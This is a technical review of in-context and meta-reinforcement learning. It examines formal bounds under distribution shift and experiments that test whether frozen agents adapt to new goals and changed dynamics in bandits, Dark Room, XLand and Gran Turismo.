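Bits measure how much the agent has to find out, but the amount of exploration this takes can vary widely. In this example, the dynamics are much easier to identify than the goal. On open floor, the first key press distinguishes five possible effects and so yields log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. After trying four different keys, the agent can infer the fifth key's effect by elimination. For the goal, the first unrewarded square rules out only one of 100 candidates and yields about 0.014 bits, and even an efficient search has to check about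 50 squares on average.

The amount of planning required also varies, so new dynamics can be harder to act on even when they are easy to identify. Once a Dark Room agent knows what each key does, it only has to translate each move. For a simulated walking robot, a change in gravity may be a single unknown number, but the robot may need a different gait, and knowing the number does not provide one.

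The Bayesian account also doesn't explain success on held-out tasks inside the trained range. The 20 goal squares that Lee and colleagues held out had zero probability in training, just like cell 6, so neither Bayes' rule nor the theorem explains why their network could reach them. If the network learned a smooth function from goals to directions, it would behave as if its prior covered the whole grid.

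When meta-training varies a factor widely, the network has many examples to interpolate between, which it lacks when the factor is held fixed. This is a good reason to expect within-family tests to be easier than across-family tests, for both goals and dynamics, but it relies on how neural networks generalise rather than on Bayesian optimality.

### What the formal bounds cover

Several results limit how much reward an agent can lose when training and test conditions differ. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, study agents with the wrong prior. They measure the error by total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For Thompson sampling on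 a bandit over H steps, they prove

reward lost through the wrong prior ≤ 2 · H² · TV · B

where B is the largest possible gap between the best and worst arms' average rewards.

One factor of H comes from the probability that the wrong prior changes the agent's behaviour. At each step, the two agents' action probabilities differ by at most 2 · TV on average, so their histories diverge within H steps with probability at most 2 · H · TV. The other factor comes from the size of the loss, since an agent whose history has changed can lose up to B on each of the H steps.

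The guarantee weakens quickly as tasks get longer. With B = 1 and 20 steps, a distance of 0.01 limits the loss to 8 out of a possible 20. At a distance of 0.025, the limit reaches 20 and guarantees nothing. Simchowitz and colleagues also construct priors for which the loss grows with H² · TV, so no general bound for Thompson sampling can do much better.

A Bayes-optimal agent is less sensitive. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, any fixed policy's average return differs by at most H · TV between the two distributions. A policy that is optimal for the wrong distribution therefore loses at most 2 · H · TV on the right one. In the 20-step example with a distance of 0.01, the loss is at most 0.4.

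Longer experience can correct a wrong prior, provided the prior gives the true task some probability, a condition called a "grain of truth". The agent's prior in the eight-cell test does not meet this condition. Simchowitz and colleagues allow the posterior to be any distribution once the history is impossible under the prior, so their framework also does not determine what the agent does after the fourth unrewarded visit. They state that their bounds extend from bandits to general decision problems with hidden states, which include tasks with unknown dynamics.

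Lee and colleagues measure the mismatch by a ratio. Let C be the largest value, over all tasks, of the task's probability in the test divided by its probability in training. For tasks with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, their bound on the expected regret over K episodes is of order

C · H^(3/2) · S · √(A · K)

up to logarithmic factors. Regret is the reward lost compared with the best policy for the task. The bound grows with the square root of K, so the average loss per episode shrinks as the agent gains experience.

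The two measures treat the same changes differently, as the eight-cell example shows.

| Training tasks | Test tasks | C | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in cells 1–4 | Goal always in cell 4 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Goal in cells 1–4 | Goal in cells 1–4 in 99% of trials, cells 5–8 in 1% | infinite | 0.01 |
| Goal in cells 5–8 in 0.1% of trials, otherwise cells 1–4 | Goal always in cell 6 | 4,000 | 0.99975 |
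| Goal in cells 1–4 | Goal always in cell 6 | infinite | 1 |
| Goal in cells 1–4, normal keys | Goal in cells 1–4, swapped keys | infinite | 1 |

The bound with C allows a large change in how often each task occurs, as long as every test task had some probability in training. The bounds with TV allow tasks that training never included, as long as they are rare at test time. Neither kind of bound covers an agent that always faces a task from outside training.

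A goal in cell 6 and a swapped pair of keys receive the same scores because neither measure accounts for how similar two tasks are. Both would count a goal in cell 5 as just as far from training as one in cell 8. Practical experience suggests that similarity matters a great deal to neural networks, but Ortega and colleagues were not aware of any adequate formal language for describing the structure of tasks or comparing two classes of them.

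*Transformers as Decision Makers* addresses a mismatch in behaviour. Training and test environments come from the same distribution, but the algorithm that collected the training histories may act differently from the expert that the network learns to imitate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the network's total reward and its target's is at most

c · T² · √R · ( √(log(N · T/δ)/n) + √ε )

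Here T is the number of steps, n the number of training histories, N a measure of the size of the class of networks, ε the error of the best network in that class, and c a constant. R measures how differently the two algorithms act. In Algorithm Distillation they are the same, so R is 1. If the target always chose one particular action and the data came from random choices among five, R would be 5ᵀ, or about 10¹⁴ for 20 steps. More training histories reduce this part of the bound, but they cannot make up for environments that the training distribution leaves out.

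The same work shows that a transformer can implement a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. It gives weights with which a transformer of 2H + 8 layers runs a version of UCB-VI for episodes of H steps. UCB-VI estimates the dynamics from past transitions, favours actions that it has seldom tried, and plans backwards from the end of the episode. Given enough episodes, a network with those weights could cope with both a goal in cell 6 and swapped keys, because UCB-VI does not need either to be familiar. However, meta-training on the eight-cell tasks would not single out those weights, because other networks could imitate UCB-VI equally well on the training histories and behave differently elsewhere.

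A very simple network may have less freedom to do this. Moeini and colleagues describe work by Park and colleagues (2024) on a transformer with a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the standard mechanism. If training minimises regret, the best weights for this network implement Follow-The-Regularized-Leader, a classical algorithm whose guarantee holds for any sequence of bounded losses. In this case, training determines how the network behaves even on problems unlike those in the training data, as long as the format is the same. Moeini and colleagues caution that such analyses rely on simplified models and training methods, and that it remains an open problem why recent large agents generalise further than the early ones.

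## Experiments that change the reward and keep the environment

The most direct test of retargeting changes what earns a reward and keeps the environment the same. The new goal can be an unseen position inside the trained range, a position outside that range, or a kind of goal that never occurred in training. Most studies test only goals inside the range, as *Meta-DT* (2024) points out, and in-context reinforcement learners usually reach them. With frozen weights, they do much worse on goals outside the range.

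### Bandits and mazes

In a bandit, only the rewards can change. Duan and colleagues gave each arm a random probability of paying out, between 0 and 1, and compared their RL² network with standard algorithms on 1,000 such problems. With ten arms and 100 pulls, the network earned 83.5 on average, compared with 49.9 for random choice, 76.7 for Thompson sampling, and 82.8 for the Gittins index, which approximates the Bayes-optimal strategy. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. A network with the same architecture matched the Gittins index after learning to imitate it, so the shortfall came from the training algorithm, not the network's capacity.

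Duan and colleagues also trained an agent on 1,000 small mazes and tested it on 1,000 new ones. Its successful trips averaged 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second, and did not get shorter in later episodes. In mazes larger than any in training, it reached the target about 97% of the time. However, its second trip was at least as short as its first in only 71% of these mazes, compared with 92% of the small ones. These tests do not isolate the effect of changing the reward, because the walls changed along with the target. The target was also a red block that the agent could see, so the agent could have learned to head for anything red.

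Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues from Botvinick's group tested the same idea independently in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016). They trained a recurrent network on 20,000 two-armed bandits with 100 pulls each, froze its weights, and tested it on 300 new ones. It lost more reward than the Gittins index but less than Thompson sampling or UCB, a rule that favours arms with high average payoffs or few pulls. These results average the best five of 100 training configurations, so they don't represent a typical run.

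In another of their experiments, the agent had to choose between two photographs, one of which gave a reward of 1 and the other −1. The photographs changed sides at random between choices, and each episode used a new pair. After training on 1,000 photographs, the best networks were tested on 1,000 new ones. Their first choice in each episode was a guess, but they always picked the rewarded photograph after that. Only 43% of training runs with the better architecture reached this level.

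Wang and colleagues also discuss a navigation agent from a related study. The maze layout never changed, but the goal moved among four alcoves between episodes. The agent took about 100 steps to first find the goal and about 30 to return to it, while a network without memory did not improve. This test isolates the reward, but Wang and colleagues don't mention holding out any alcove, and a network could easily store a route to each of the four.

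### Algorithm Distillation on unseen goals

Laskin and colleagues used many more goals. Besides Dark Room, they tested a harder version with a larger room, where the goal gives a reward only once per episode. In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, each of which gives a reward of 1. In Watermaze, a three-dimensional environment, the agent must find a hidden platform using camera images. The table compares the trained transformer with an RL² agent trained for a billion steps, which Laskin and colleagues treat as an approximate upper limit.

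| Environment | Possible goals | Training histories | Length of test | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room, 9 × 9 | 81 squares | 2,000 | 1,000 episodes of 20 steps | Matches RL² |
| Dark Room (Hard), 17 × 17 | 289 squares | 2,000 | 1,000 episodes | Matches RL² |
| Dark Key-to-Door, 9 × 9 | 6,561 pairs of squares | 2,000 | 1,000 episodes of 50 steps | Matches RL² |
| Watermaze | Continuous positions | 4,000 | 160 episodes of 50 steps | Within 13% of RL² |

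The comparison network trained only on expert behaviour either failed to improve or got worse in every environment except Key-to-Door. Experts already know where the goal is, so the network's training data contained no examples of searching for it. The network improved slightly in Key-to-Door because each episode starts at a random square, sometimes next to the key.

The Dark Room result is hard to interpret as a test of new goals because Laskin and colleagues mention held-out test data but do not state how many of the 81 squares they held out. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer's test is clearer because it is known to have used 20 held-out squares.

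Key-to-Door is more informative, since training included fewer than 2,000 of its 6,561 tasks. Laskin and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks. Networks trained on 1, 9 or 18 tasks did not improve on the test tasks. Those trained on 37, 75 or 151 improved somewhat over 300 episodes, and those trained on 1,212 or 2,424 did best.

Across the 1,212 tasks, each square holds the key about 15 times on average and the door about 15 times, so the network had ample practice with individual squares and only the pairings were new. It could reach near-optimal performance by remembering two locations and applying the same "go to this square" skill to each. The result rules out a separate stored policy for each of the 6,561 tasks, but a much smaller set of skills is enough.

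Laskin and colleagues also ran the bandit test in which the better rewards were usually on odd-numbered arms during training and on even-numbered arms afterwards. Their transformer did nearly as well as UCB, the algorithm it had learned to imitate, while RL² did well on the training distribution but noticeably worse after the shift. This is probably because UCB tries every arm and has no built-in preference for odd ones, so a transformer trained on its histories learns to explore the same way. RL² learns by maximising reward, which encourages it to favour the arms that were usually better in training. The transformer's advantage may therefore come from imitating an unbiased algorithm rather than from a better ability to pursue new goals.

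### Goals outside the trained range

Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measured what happens when the training and test goals do not overlap. In their navigation task, the agent starts at the centre of a circle and must reach an unknown point on its edge. They divided the edge into four quarters, trained on one and tested on the others. They also trained a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah on one range of target speeds and tested it on others. They scored each agent by

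score = (R_adapted − R_untrained) / (R_scratch − R_untrained)

where R_adapted is the agent's return after adapting, R_untrained is the return of a network with its initial weights, and R_scratch is the return of an agent trained from scratch on the test task. A score of 0 is therefore no better than an untrained network.

| Test | RL², frozen | VariBAD, frozen | RL², weights updated | VariBAD, weights updated | MAML |
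|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, reward at every step | −0.49 | −0.20 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Navigation, reward only near the goal | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Half-cheetah, new target speeds | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Half-cheetah, trained on speed and tested on direction | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

VariBAD is an in-context method that infers the task in one part of the network and chooses actions in another. MAML is gradient-based, so it updates its weights on each new task. With frozen weights, neither in-context method did appreciably better than an untrained network on new positions or speeds. Scores also tended to fall as test goals moved further from the training goals. On the navigation tasks, for example, agents transferred worse to the opposite quarter than to a neighbouring one.

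Training from scratch also solves the tasks, and scores 1 by definition, so the large gains from updating the weights don't show that the frozen networks could almost solve them.

Poor exploration could explain the failures when the agent is rewarded only near the goal. MAML scored zero because it explored only in its trained direction and so received no reward to learn from.

The first row of the table is harder to explain this way, because the reward there is the negative distance to the goal, so every step gives information about the goal's location. Suppose an agent has trained with goals on the right-hand quarter of a circle with radius 1, and takes a step of 0.1 to the right from the centre. In training, this step always reduced its distance to the goal to between 0.90 and 0.93. If the goal is now at the far left, the distance rises to 1.10. A few such readings are enough to locate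 the goal. Yet the frozen RL² agent did worse on average than an untrained network. It failed to use informative rewards, but we can't tell from the score whether it misjudged where the goal was or located it correctly and could not get there.

Lee and Chung (2021), in *Improving Generalization in Meta-RL with Imaginary Tasks from Latent Dynamics Mixture*, found one way training can rule out new goals. They divided a grid's possible goals into 18 for training and 27 for testing. Part of their system learned to predict rewards from the agent's state and an internal description of the task. It predicted zero reward for the test squares whatever the task description, because it had learned that those squares never gave a reward. An agent relying on such a predictor would avoid them.

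Lee and Chung reduced the problem by randomly hiding the predictor's other inputs, which made it rely on the task description. They also created imaginary tasks by blending the descriptions of several training tasks. Blending "run north" with "run east" can produce a north-easterly goal. Agents that practised on these tasks did better than standard methods, including RL², on unseen goals in the grid and in simulated robot tasks, without any weight updates at test time. But practising on imaginary goals widens the training distribution, so the improvement doesn't show that an agent trained only on the original goals could search for new ones.

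Preparing an agent for more goals can make its search for the right one longer. *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Ajay, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) analyses this effect in a simplified setting. The agent ends each episode at one possible goal until it finds the right one, and returns there afterwards. If it tries goal g with probability d(g), it needs 1/d(g) episodes on average to find it. If goal g occurs in training with probability p(g), the average search is shortest when d(g) is proportional to √p(g).

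Suppose ten of 100 possible goals make up 99% of the training tasks. An agent with the best strategy for this distribution finds each of the ten common goals in about 13 episodes but needs about 390 for each of the others. Trying all goals equally often would take an average of 100 episodes to find each one. Because no single strategy suits both common and rare goals, Ajay and colleagues train several agents for different amounts of change between training and test tasks, then use a bandit algorithm to choose among them at test time.

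Wang and colleagues found a similar dependence on the training range in bandits. They trained networks on pairs of arms whose payout probabilities added up to 1. Networks trained on probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, or of 0.25 and 0.75, also did well when the probabilities could take any value. Networks trained only on 0.4 and 0.6 generalised relatively poorly, even to pairs with a much more obvious best arm.

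*Meta-DT* reports a more positive result for a simulated four-legged robot that must run in a given direction. The system trained on directions from 0 to 1.5π radians and outperformed its baselines on the remaining quarter-circle. But 0 and 2π are the same direction, so the gap has trained directions on both sides. The system may be interpolating across those 90 degrees, which is easier than extrapolating beyond a range.

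Updating the weights does not fully remove the sensitivity to training goals. *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested MAML after a single update and found that slightly shifting the region of training goals ruined its performance elsewhere. Xiong and colleagues gave MAML a much larger adaptation budget, which may explain its better results. More recent work targets this problem directly. *Task-Aware Virtual Training* (2025), for example, evaluates agents on tasks from a distribution entirely separate from the training distribution.

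### New kinds of goal

Moving a target changes a number in the reward function, while a new kind of goal changes the function's form. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) illustrates the difference with a robot arm, which might have to move an object to a different place or open a window instead. If meta-training used only one form of reward, testing on a different form is an across-family test, even in the same environment.

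In Xiong and colleagues' fourth test, the half-cheetah first learned to run at specific speeds and then had to run as far as possible forwards or backwards. The frozen RL² agent scored 0.22, higher than its scores for new positions and speeds. This isn't necessarily evidence of adaptation, because an agent that has learned to run forwards at a moderate speed will collect some reward for running forwards without responding to the new rewards.

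Wang and colleagues trained networks on pairs of arms whose payout probabilities added up to 1, then tested them on arms with independent probabilities. The actions and the range of payouts stayed the same, but performance suffered. In training, if one arm paid out 30% of the time, the other paid out 70%, so switching was correct. With independent arms, the other might pay out only 10% of the time, and an agent that still switches ends up with the worse arm.

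Neither experiment tests whether an agent can combine familiar goals in an unfamiliar way. Laskin and colleagues had already trained their Key-to-Door agents to find a key and then a door, so only the locations were new. They did not try the task on an agent trained only to reach single squares.

### Whether the rewards redirect the agent

An agent may do well on a new goal without using its rewards if the observations reveal the goal, as they do in Duan and colleagues' mazes. It may also do well because it has learned which goals are common. In the odd-and-even bandit, the network trained on expert behaviour beat random guessing on the training distribution, although it did not reliably learn within a trial. A fixed preference for odd arms would produce this result.

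In the clearest control, Wang and colleagues withheld the reward input and left the other inputs unchanged. Performance fell to chance on all their bandit problems and on a short planning task. They do not state whether they retrained the network or removed the input from a trained one, but it makes little difference here because without rewards, nothing in a bandit indicates which arm is better, so no agent could beat chance. The control confirms that the goal did not leak in through another input, but it cannot show how the network uses rewards when it has them.

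Neither Duan and colleagues nor Laskin and colleagues report a test that removes or shuffles the rewards. Dark Room's design partly makes up for this, because only a reward can reveal the right square. After the first reward, however, the agent's own behaviour can also indicate the square. If the agent went to one square and stayed there, it could repeat those moves in the next episode without consulting the rewards again. Moving only the reward labels in the recorded context to a different square would show whether the agent follows the rewards or repeats its earlier moves.

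*Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations* (2026) shows another way to design such a control, in a study of networks that predict people's choices. The experimenters kept each person's choices but replaced the rewards with another participant's sequence. This breaks the link between choices and outcomes while the input still looks like an ordinary record. Deleting the rewards can disrupt a network's predictions simply because it has never received an input without them. For an agent that acts, the replacement rewards would also need to be consistent with one possible goal, or its behaviour would be hard to interpret.

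*From Memories to Maps* (2025) used a simpler control, setting every reward in the context to zero for transformers trained for in-context reinforcement learning. The reported effect is on the network's internal representation of the environment, where rewards sometimes push the rewarded location further from the other locations. This result does not establish how zeroing the rewards would affect the agent's behaviour.

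Wang and colleagues came closest to reversing the rewards during a run. In one set of two-armed bandits, the payout probabilities changed within each 100-step episode, rarely in some episodes and often in others. The network lost less reward than Thompson sampling, UCB or a standard learning rule with the best fixed learning rate. It also gave more weight to recent rewards when the probabilities changed often. This is good evidence that continuing rewards can redirect a frozen network. But the network had trained on such changes, so the result does not show how an agent trained without them would respond.

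Laskin and colleagues kept the goal fixed throughout each test, so their results don't show how Algorithm Distillation responds when the goal moves. An agent in Dark Room might keep returning to the old square after such a move. But its context holds only the most recent steps, so the old rewards would drop out after a few episodes and the agent might start exploring again. It could then find the new goal without ever detecting that the old one had moved. An experimenter would have to check whether the agent changed course before the old rewards left its context.

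In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, Run and Ding (2026) argue that tests on held-out tasks cannot show whether an agent recovers from a change or rejects outdated evidence. They recommend measuring how quickly performance recovers and how much old context affects it.

Agents that receive their goal directly can switch goals more easily. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes a test on 500 simple games in which the experimenters changed the agent's stated goal partway through an episode. The agent scored almost the same as one whose memory they had reset at the switch, even though its goal had never changed mid-episode in training. This shows that a frozen network can change goals mid-episode, but the agent did not have to infer the new goal from rewards.

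### Evidence about search

Most of these environments require very little planning. Dark Room has no obstacles, so an agent that knows the goal's coordinates can compare them with its own and move to reduce the difference. The same rule works for both stages of Key-to-Door. Watermaze has infinitely many goal positions, but an agent can reach them using a smooth mapping from position to direction, without considering alternative routes. Stored successor features could also handle all three, since the effects of the agent's actions never change.

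The failures are equally ambiguous, since a planner may also look in the wrong places or misread the rewards.

Wang and colleagues tried to detect planning with a task from neuroscience. The agent chooses between two actions. The first leads to state A 75% of the time and to state B otherwise, and the second has the opposite probabilities. In each episode, one state gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. Suppose the agent takes the second action, lands in A, and receives a reward. An agent that simply repeats rewarded actions will choose the second action again, but one that takes the transition probabilities into account will switch to the first, which is more likely to lead to A.

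The trained network switched, which neuroscientists usually interpret as a sign of look-ahead planning. However, the transition probabilities were the same in every episode, so the network could have made the same choices by storing two rules, one to take the first action if A is rewarded and one to take the second if B is rewarded. Wang and colleagues suspected that their network worked in roughly this way. They thought more varied training might produce something closer to planning, and pointed to earlier recurrent networks that, after training on random mazes, approximated dynamic programming, a standard method for computing the best route to a goal.

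## Experiments that change the dynamics

An agent can follow every new reward using routes stored in its weights if the environment's dynamics are fixed, but it can't rely on those routes when the effects of its actions change. Lee and colleagues tested their Decision-Pretrained Transformer on both new rewards and changed action effects. Both tests used the same 10 × 10 Dark Room and 100-step episodes, so the results are easy to compare.

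### New goals and new keys in Dark Room

For the 20 held-out goals, Lee and colleagues first gave the network a record of 100 steps by another agent. When that agent moved at random, it earned 1.1 per episode on average, and the network earned 61.5 using its record. With an expert's record, the network was close to optimal. Walking straight to the goal from a corner would earn about 92, averaged over all the squares, so the network fell well short with the random records. This is probably because a random walk often misses the goal, and its record then rules out only the squares it visited.

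The network also did well from a cold start. It solved the tasks faster than Algorithm Distillation and reached a higher final return than RL², while a conventional algorithm learning from scratch made no significant progress in 40 episodes. All three in-context methods did about as well on the held-out squares as on the training squares. (The held-out squares also supplied the validation data, so they may have influenced the choice of model.)

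In the second experiment, Lee and colleagues kept the goal in one corner and scrambled the five keys. Given 100 recorded steps, the network found the optimal policy for all 20 held-out orderings and earned a return of 83. That is the maximum if the goal is in the opposite corner, 18 moves away, because the agent earns a reward on step 18 and on each of the 82 steps after it. Without any recorded steps, the network was nearly optimal after one episode.

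So this method worked better with new dynamics than with new goals. Identifying either one takes about the same number of bits, but trying five keys takes far less exploration than searching 100 squares.

The result is still a within-family success, because the network had already trained on other orderings of the same keys.

Another Dark Room experiment comes closer to testing planning. Lee and colleagues trained a network on expert demonstrations of two tasks, then tested it on a third, giving it only demonstrations of the first two in context. The network combined parts of the two routes into an optimal route to the third goal. A planner would do this, but because the room has no obstacles, a smooth mapping from goals to directions might do it too.

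### Hidden rules in the Adaptive Agent's world

A network can cover almost all of a set of 120 key orderings in training. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, used a space of more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Their Adaptive Agent, developed at DeepMind, acts in XLand 2.0, a simulated three-dimensional world of coloured objects, which it sees through a first-person camera. Each task has its own rules for what happens when objects meet. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, a purple cube might replace them both.

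Each rule consists of a condition and a possibly empty list of objects to create. The experimenters can show the agent the rules or hide them. They can hide a whole rule, so the agent knows only that the rule exists, or mask one object wherever the rules mention it. They can also mask the relation that triggers a rule, so the agent knows which objects matter but not what to do with them.

Suppose the goal is to be near a purple cube, and the world contains a yellow sphere, a black cube and a red pyramid. The sphere and the black cube make a purple cube, but the sphere and the pyramid destroy each other. An agent that tries the sphere and the pyramid first loses the sphere and cannot succeed in that trial. The world then resets, but the agent keeps its memory, so it can try the other pair.

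A trial lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, and each training episode contains one to six trials of the same task. The agent is a transformer trained by reinforcement learning, on the same principle as RL². At every step it receives the camera image, its last action and reward, the current trial and time, and any parts of the rules that the experimenters have left visible.

The agent also receives an encoding of the goal, so it does not need rewards to discover what to pursue, though it can use them to tell whether it has succeeded. It must still discover how the objects behave. Its results are therefore mainly evidence about adapting to new dynamics, and only indirectly about retargeting through rewards.

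Bauer and colleagues drew the training tasks from a pool of 25 billion, made by combining 50,000 layouts with 500,000 sets of goals and rules. An automatic curriculum favoured tasks at the edge of the agent's ability. The single-agent version trained for 100 billion steps, about 400 years of play at the agent's rate of 7.5 steps a second.

They then tested the agent on 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator. They divided its reward in the last trial by that of an agent fine-tuned on the test tasks. With more trials, the frozen agent's score improved on over 80% of the tasks. The largest gain came between one trial and two, and the agent was still improving at 13 trials, although no training episode had contained more than six.

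On a task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the agent tried different combinations of objects until it found the solution or reached a dead end. In later trials it collected the right objects more efficiently, and when given eight trials, it scored close to the adjusted agent.

Agents trained on at most six trials stopped improving after 13 trials. When Bauer and colleagues trained with up to 24 trials and a longer memory, the agents kept improving through episodes of more than half an hour. Agents that have longer to learn during meta-training can therefore keep learning for longer with frozen weights.

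**Comparison with people.** Bauer and colleagues tested human players and the agent on 30 handwritten tasks. Both improved over successive trials, and the agent's median score rose at least as steeply as the players', especially in the early trials. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so learning rates can be compared more reliably than absolute scores. The comparison covers learning within one task, and the agent had already spent centuries of simulated time in that world.

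People could solve a task called Spacer Tool, in which one object has to be used as a tool to move another, but the agent could not. Bauer and colleagues point out that such situations are extremely rare in XLand. They also gave the agent human demonstrations on some tasks. This worked remarkably well in a few cases, but they found that demonstrations could not overcome the limits of the agent's training distribution. The agent also solved a task that people could not, which had difficult controls and fully visible rules.

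XLand tasks vary in their layout, goal, rules and other players, but the camera, the controls and the physics of moving and carrying things stay the same. The test rules were new combinations of relations and objects that the agent already knew. The 1,000-task result is therefore a within-family test, though the family is too large for the agent to have stored a separate solution for each task. The hand-written tasks use the same relations and objects in a different mix.

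Agents trained on the larger family, a pool of 25 billion tasks, scored higher than agents of the same size trained on 200 million, particularly on the lowest-scoring tasks. The larger network gained more from the bigger pool, which suggests that large networks are especially prone to overfitting when the pool is small.

A fairly simple procedure could produce much of the agent's seemingly purposeful exploration: try an untried pair, remember the outcome, and repeat whatever worked. Tasks in which one rule creates an object that another rule needs would be harder to solve this way. So would tasks with several visible rules and only one trial, because the agent would have to work out a sequence before it had any experience to repeat. The overall scores mix these tasks with simpler ones. During training the network learned to predict rewards and its own actions, but only four steps ahead, or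 about half a second. Bauer and colleagues do not describe the agent searching over future actions when it acts.

### Physics outside the trained range

XLand's test rules came from the same generator as its training rules. A harder test is to set a physical quantity outside the range used in training. Packer, Gao and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They used six simulated control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart and making a half-cheetah walk, and varied quantities such as mass, length and friction while keeping the goals the same.

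Each problem had three versions. In the fixed version, every quantity kept its normal value. The random version drew new values for each environment from a range around normal, and the extreme version drew them from just outside that range. For example, a pendulum's length ranged from 0.75 to 1.25 in the random version, and from 0.5 to 0.75 or 1.25 to 1.5 in the extreme version.

Packer and colleagues compared agents trained conventionally with A2C and PPO to RL² agents trained with the same two algorithms. The conventional agents used either a feed-forward network, which has no memory, or a recurrent network whose memory was reset after every episode. The RL² agents had two episodes in each environment, and only the second counted. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes, averaged over the six problems.

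| Agent | Trained and tested on fixed version | Trained and tested on random version | Tested outside training values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, feed-forward | 78 | 77 | 64 |
| A2C, recurrent | 81 | 72 | 61 |
| PPO, feed-forward | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| PPO, recurrent | 27 | 41 | 22 |
| RL² with A2C | 46 | 46 | 34 |
| RL² with PPO | 22 | 30 | 21 |

Every agent succeeded less often outside the training values, and RL² gave no clear advantage. But RL² had already done badly in the fixed version, where there was nothing to adapt to, and Packer and colleagues found it hard to train with the experience they allowed. The recurrent network may explain RL²'s poor results with PPO, since PPO alone also failed with that network, but A2C alone did well with it. These averages therefore reflect the difficulty of training RL² in 2018 more than how well an RL² agent handles new physics.

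The pendulum results are more informative because RL² with A2C succeeded in 99.8% of episodes inside the random range. It scored 82 outside the training values.

That last score, the geometric mean of three success rates, combines tests that ought to be separate. Two of the rates come from agents trained on the fixed version and tested on the random or extreme version. This is an across-family test, since nothing varied in their training. The third comes from agents trained on the random version and tested on the extreme one, which is extrapolation. Training on the fixed version does not train an RL² agent to adapt, so including those results lowers the score without testing adaptation.

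### A hundred unfamiliar vehicles

More recent results from a racing game are more favourable. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026) trained agents to drive about 400 vehicles in Gran Turismo 7 and tested them on about 100 others. They chose the test vehicles with an algorithm that scores how unusual each one is, based on features such as mass, length, drive train and wheel size. The test set included a tiny racing kart, a pickup truck and the Tomahawk, an extremely fast and famously hard-to-control car.

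SPARC, their method, trains two policies together. The first policy is an expert that receives the vehicle's true features c and compresses them into a short code, z = ψ(c). The second, the adapter, doesn't receive the features. It reads the last 50 pairs of observations and actions, h, and learns to guess the expert's code by minimising

(φ(h) − ψ(c))²

where φ(h) is its guess. The adapter uses copies of the expert's other layers to turn the code into steering and speed control. Only the adapter drives at test time, with frozen weights.

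SPARC's history contains no rewards, so it is not an in-context reinforcement learner in the sense used here, and changing the reward could not redirect it. It is relevant because it isolates the other half of the problem, working out unfamiliar dynamics from experience.

Grooten and colleagues compared it with four alternatives. The first received only the current observation, and the second also received the recent history but had no expert to learn from. The third was RMA, an earlier method that trains the expert first and then the adapter. The fourth, the "oracle", received the vehicle's true features but no history. The table gives the share of unfamiliar vehicles with which each agent completed a lap, followed by its lap time divided by that of the game's built-in driver. An unfinished lap counts as a ratio of 2.

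| Agent | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 95.2%, 1.06 | 81.9%, 1.17 | 100%, 0.96 |
| History input | 92.6%, 1.08 | 86.7%, 1.12 | 99.3%, 0.96 |
| RMA | 97.1%, 1.06 | 78.0%, 1.30 | 100%, 0.97 |
| SPARC | 98.1%, 1.05 | 89.0%, 1.12 | 100%, 0.96 |
| Oracle | 90.9%, 1.13 | 89.6%, 1.12 | 85.3%, 1.14 |

With the training vehicles, SPARC completed laps in 99.8% of cases on Grand Valley, 95.9% on the much longer Nürburgring, and 100% on the short rallycross track. With the unusual vehicles, its completion rate was about two percentage points lower on Grand Valley, seven points lower on the Nürburgring, and the same on the rallycross track.

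An unusual vehicle may have a feature outside the training range or only combine ordinary values in an unfamiliar way, so this test mixes extrapolation with filling gaps inside the range. A second experiment separates the two more cleanly. Grooten and colleagues varied one car's engine power and mass between 75% and 125% of normal in training, then tested from 50% to 150%. Outside the trained range, SPARC completed laps at 99.9% of the settings, compared with 99.2% for RMA and 98.8% for the agent with only the current observation. The hardest settings were light cars with powerful engines.

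They also added wind to three simulated robots and tested winds across a range twice as wide as in training. History made a large difference for the half-cheetah, where SPARC averaged a return of 10,018 and the observation-only agent 5,725. For the walking robot, the two agents' returns were almost equal, at 2,528 and 2,496.

**An unplanned change in the physics.** In March 2025, a game update changed how vehicles handle. This created an across-family test, because the physics had been constant throughout training. Grooten and colleagues ran the old agents in the new version without further training. These are the completion rates for the unfamiliar vehicles on Grand Valley.

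| Agent | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 93.2% | 74.8% |
| History input | 94.2% | 72.8% |
| RMA | 95.2% | 81.6% |
| SPARC | 98.1% | 97.1% |
| Oracle | 93.2% | 91.3% |

SPARC lost only one percentage point, and its lap times rose from 1.05 to 1.07 times the built-in driver's. Grooten and colleagues attribute these small changes to SPARC's ability to adapt to conditions that are not given to it.

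The oracle's result makes that explanation less certain. The oracle has no history from which to infer the change in physics, and the features it receives describe only the vehicle. Yet it lost only two points, and only about a quarter of a point with the training vehicles, while the agent with a history but no expert lost 21. Learning from the vehicles' true features may simply have produced more robust driving. All the rates in this test correspond to whole numbers of vehicles out of 103, which suggests that each agent was run only once, so the differences between methods may also be partly luck.

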